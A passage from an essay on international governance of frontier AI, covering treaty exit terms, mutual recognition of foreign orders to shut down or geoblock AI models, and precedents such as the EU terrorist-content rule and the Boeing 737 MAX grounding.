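Members would also need to know when the restrictions could end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) covers a survey of treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, in which Finke found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A member could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which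 is roughly how long the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken so far. Finke also assumes that great powers couldn't switch off each other's chips, in which case the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation.

### Asking the developer's country to do it

Governments could achieve some of this without a world authority if the developer's country agreed to carry out other countries' justified orders, an arrangement lawyers call mutual recognition. A regulator in country D would send its order and evidence to country A, where the developer is based. Officials in A would check them by a fixed deadline and, if satisfied, issue their own order to the developer.

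Under a 2021 EU regulation, an authority in one member state can already order a company based in another to remove terrorist content within an hour. The company's home authority then has 72 hours to check the order for serious errors. This works partly because the two countries share the same law and answer to the same court.

Countries without a common court could borrow a rule from extradition, which usually requires the alleged act to be a crime in both places. A country asked to shut down a model would do so only if the danger would also justify a shutdown under its own law. A request to shut down a chatbot for discussing a massacre would fail that test in most democracies, but a request backed by evidence of attacks on hospitals might pass.

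A review would also reduce mistaken shutdowns. In the earlier example, 190 countries, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, had an 85 per cent chance of causing at least one mistaken worldwide shutdown in a year. If officials in A independently caught 95 per cent of the mistakes, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.9995^190, or about 9 per cent. The officials would also wrongly reject some valid requests, so D would need the right to reply with better evidence.

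Local orders would be much easier to recognise. If D asked to cut off only its own users, A could make the developer geoblock D without affecting access elsewhere. That would help a regulator facing a company that has no local office and ignores its letters, as Clearview did. American judges might still object on free-speech grounds, and bills in Congress would move US law away from recognising such orders by letting Americans sue foreign regulators.

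A would still make the final decision on a worldwide order, and it might refuse because it wanted to protect a valuable company or a model that its own army used. D would gain a deadline and a reasoned answer, which is more than Britain got when it lobbied the White House in June. A public refusal could also embarrass A if the predicted attack then happened.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is some evidence that pressure of this kind can work. After one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU followed on 12 March. The United States, where Boeing is based, had insisted that the plane was safe to fly but grounded it on 13 March. No international body had the power to order this, but other countries could keep the planes out of their own airspace, which is easier than keeping out an AI model.

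The US government would receive more of these requests than it sent, because most of the leading closed models are American. It would get something valuable in return if China took part, since only the Chinese government could easily have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private. The weights were published twelve days after the model launched, which would have left enough time for a 72-hour review.
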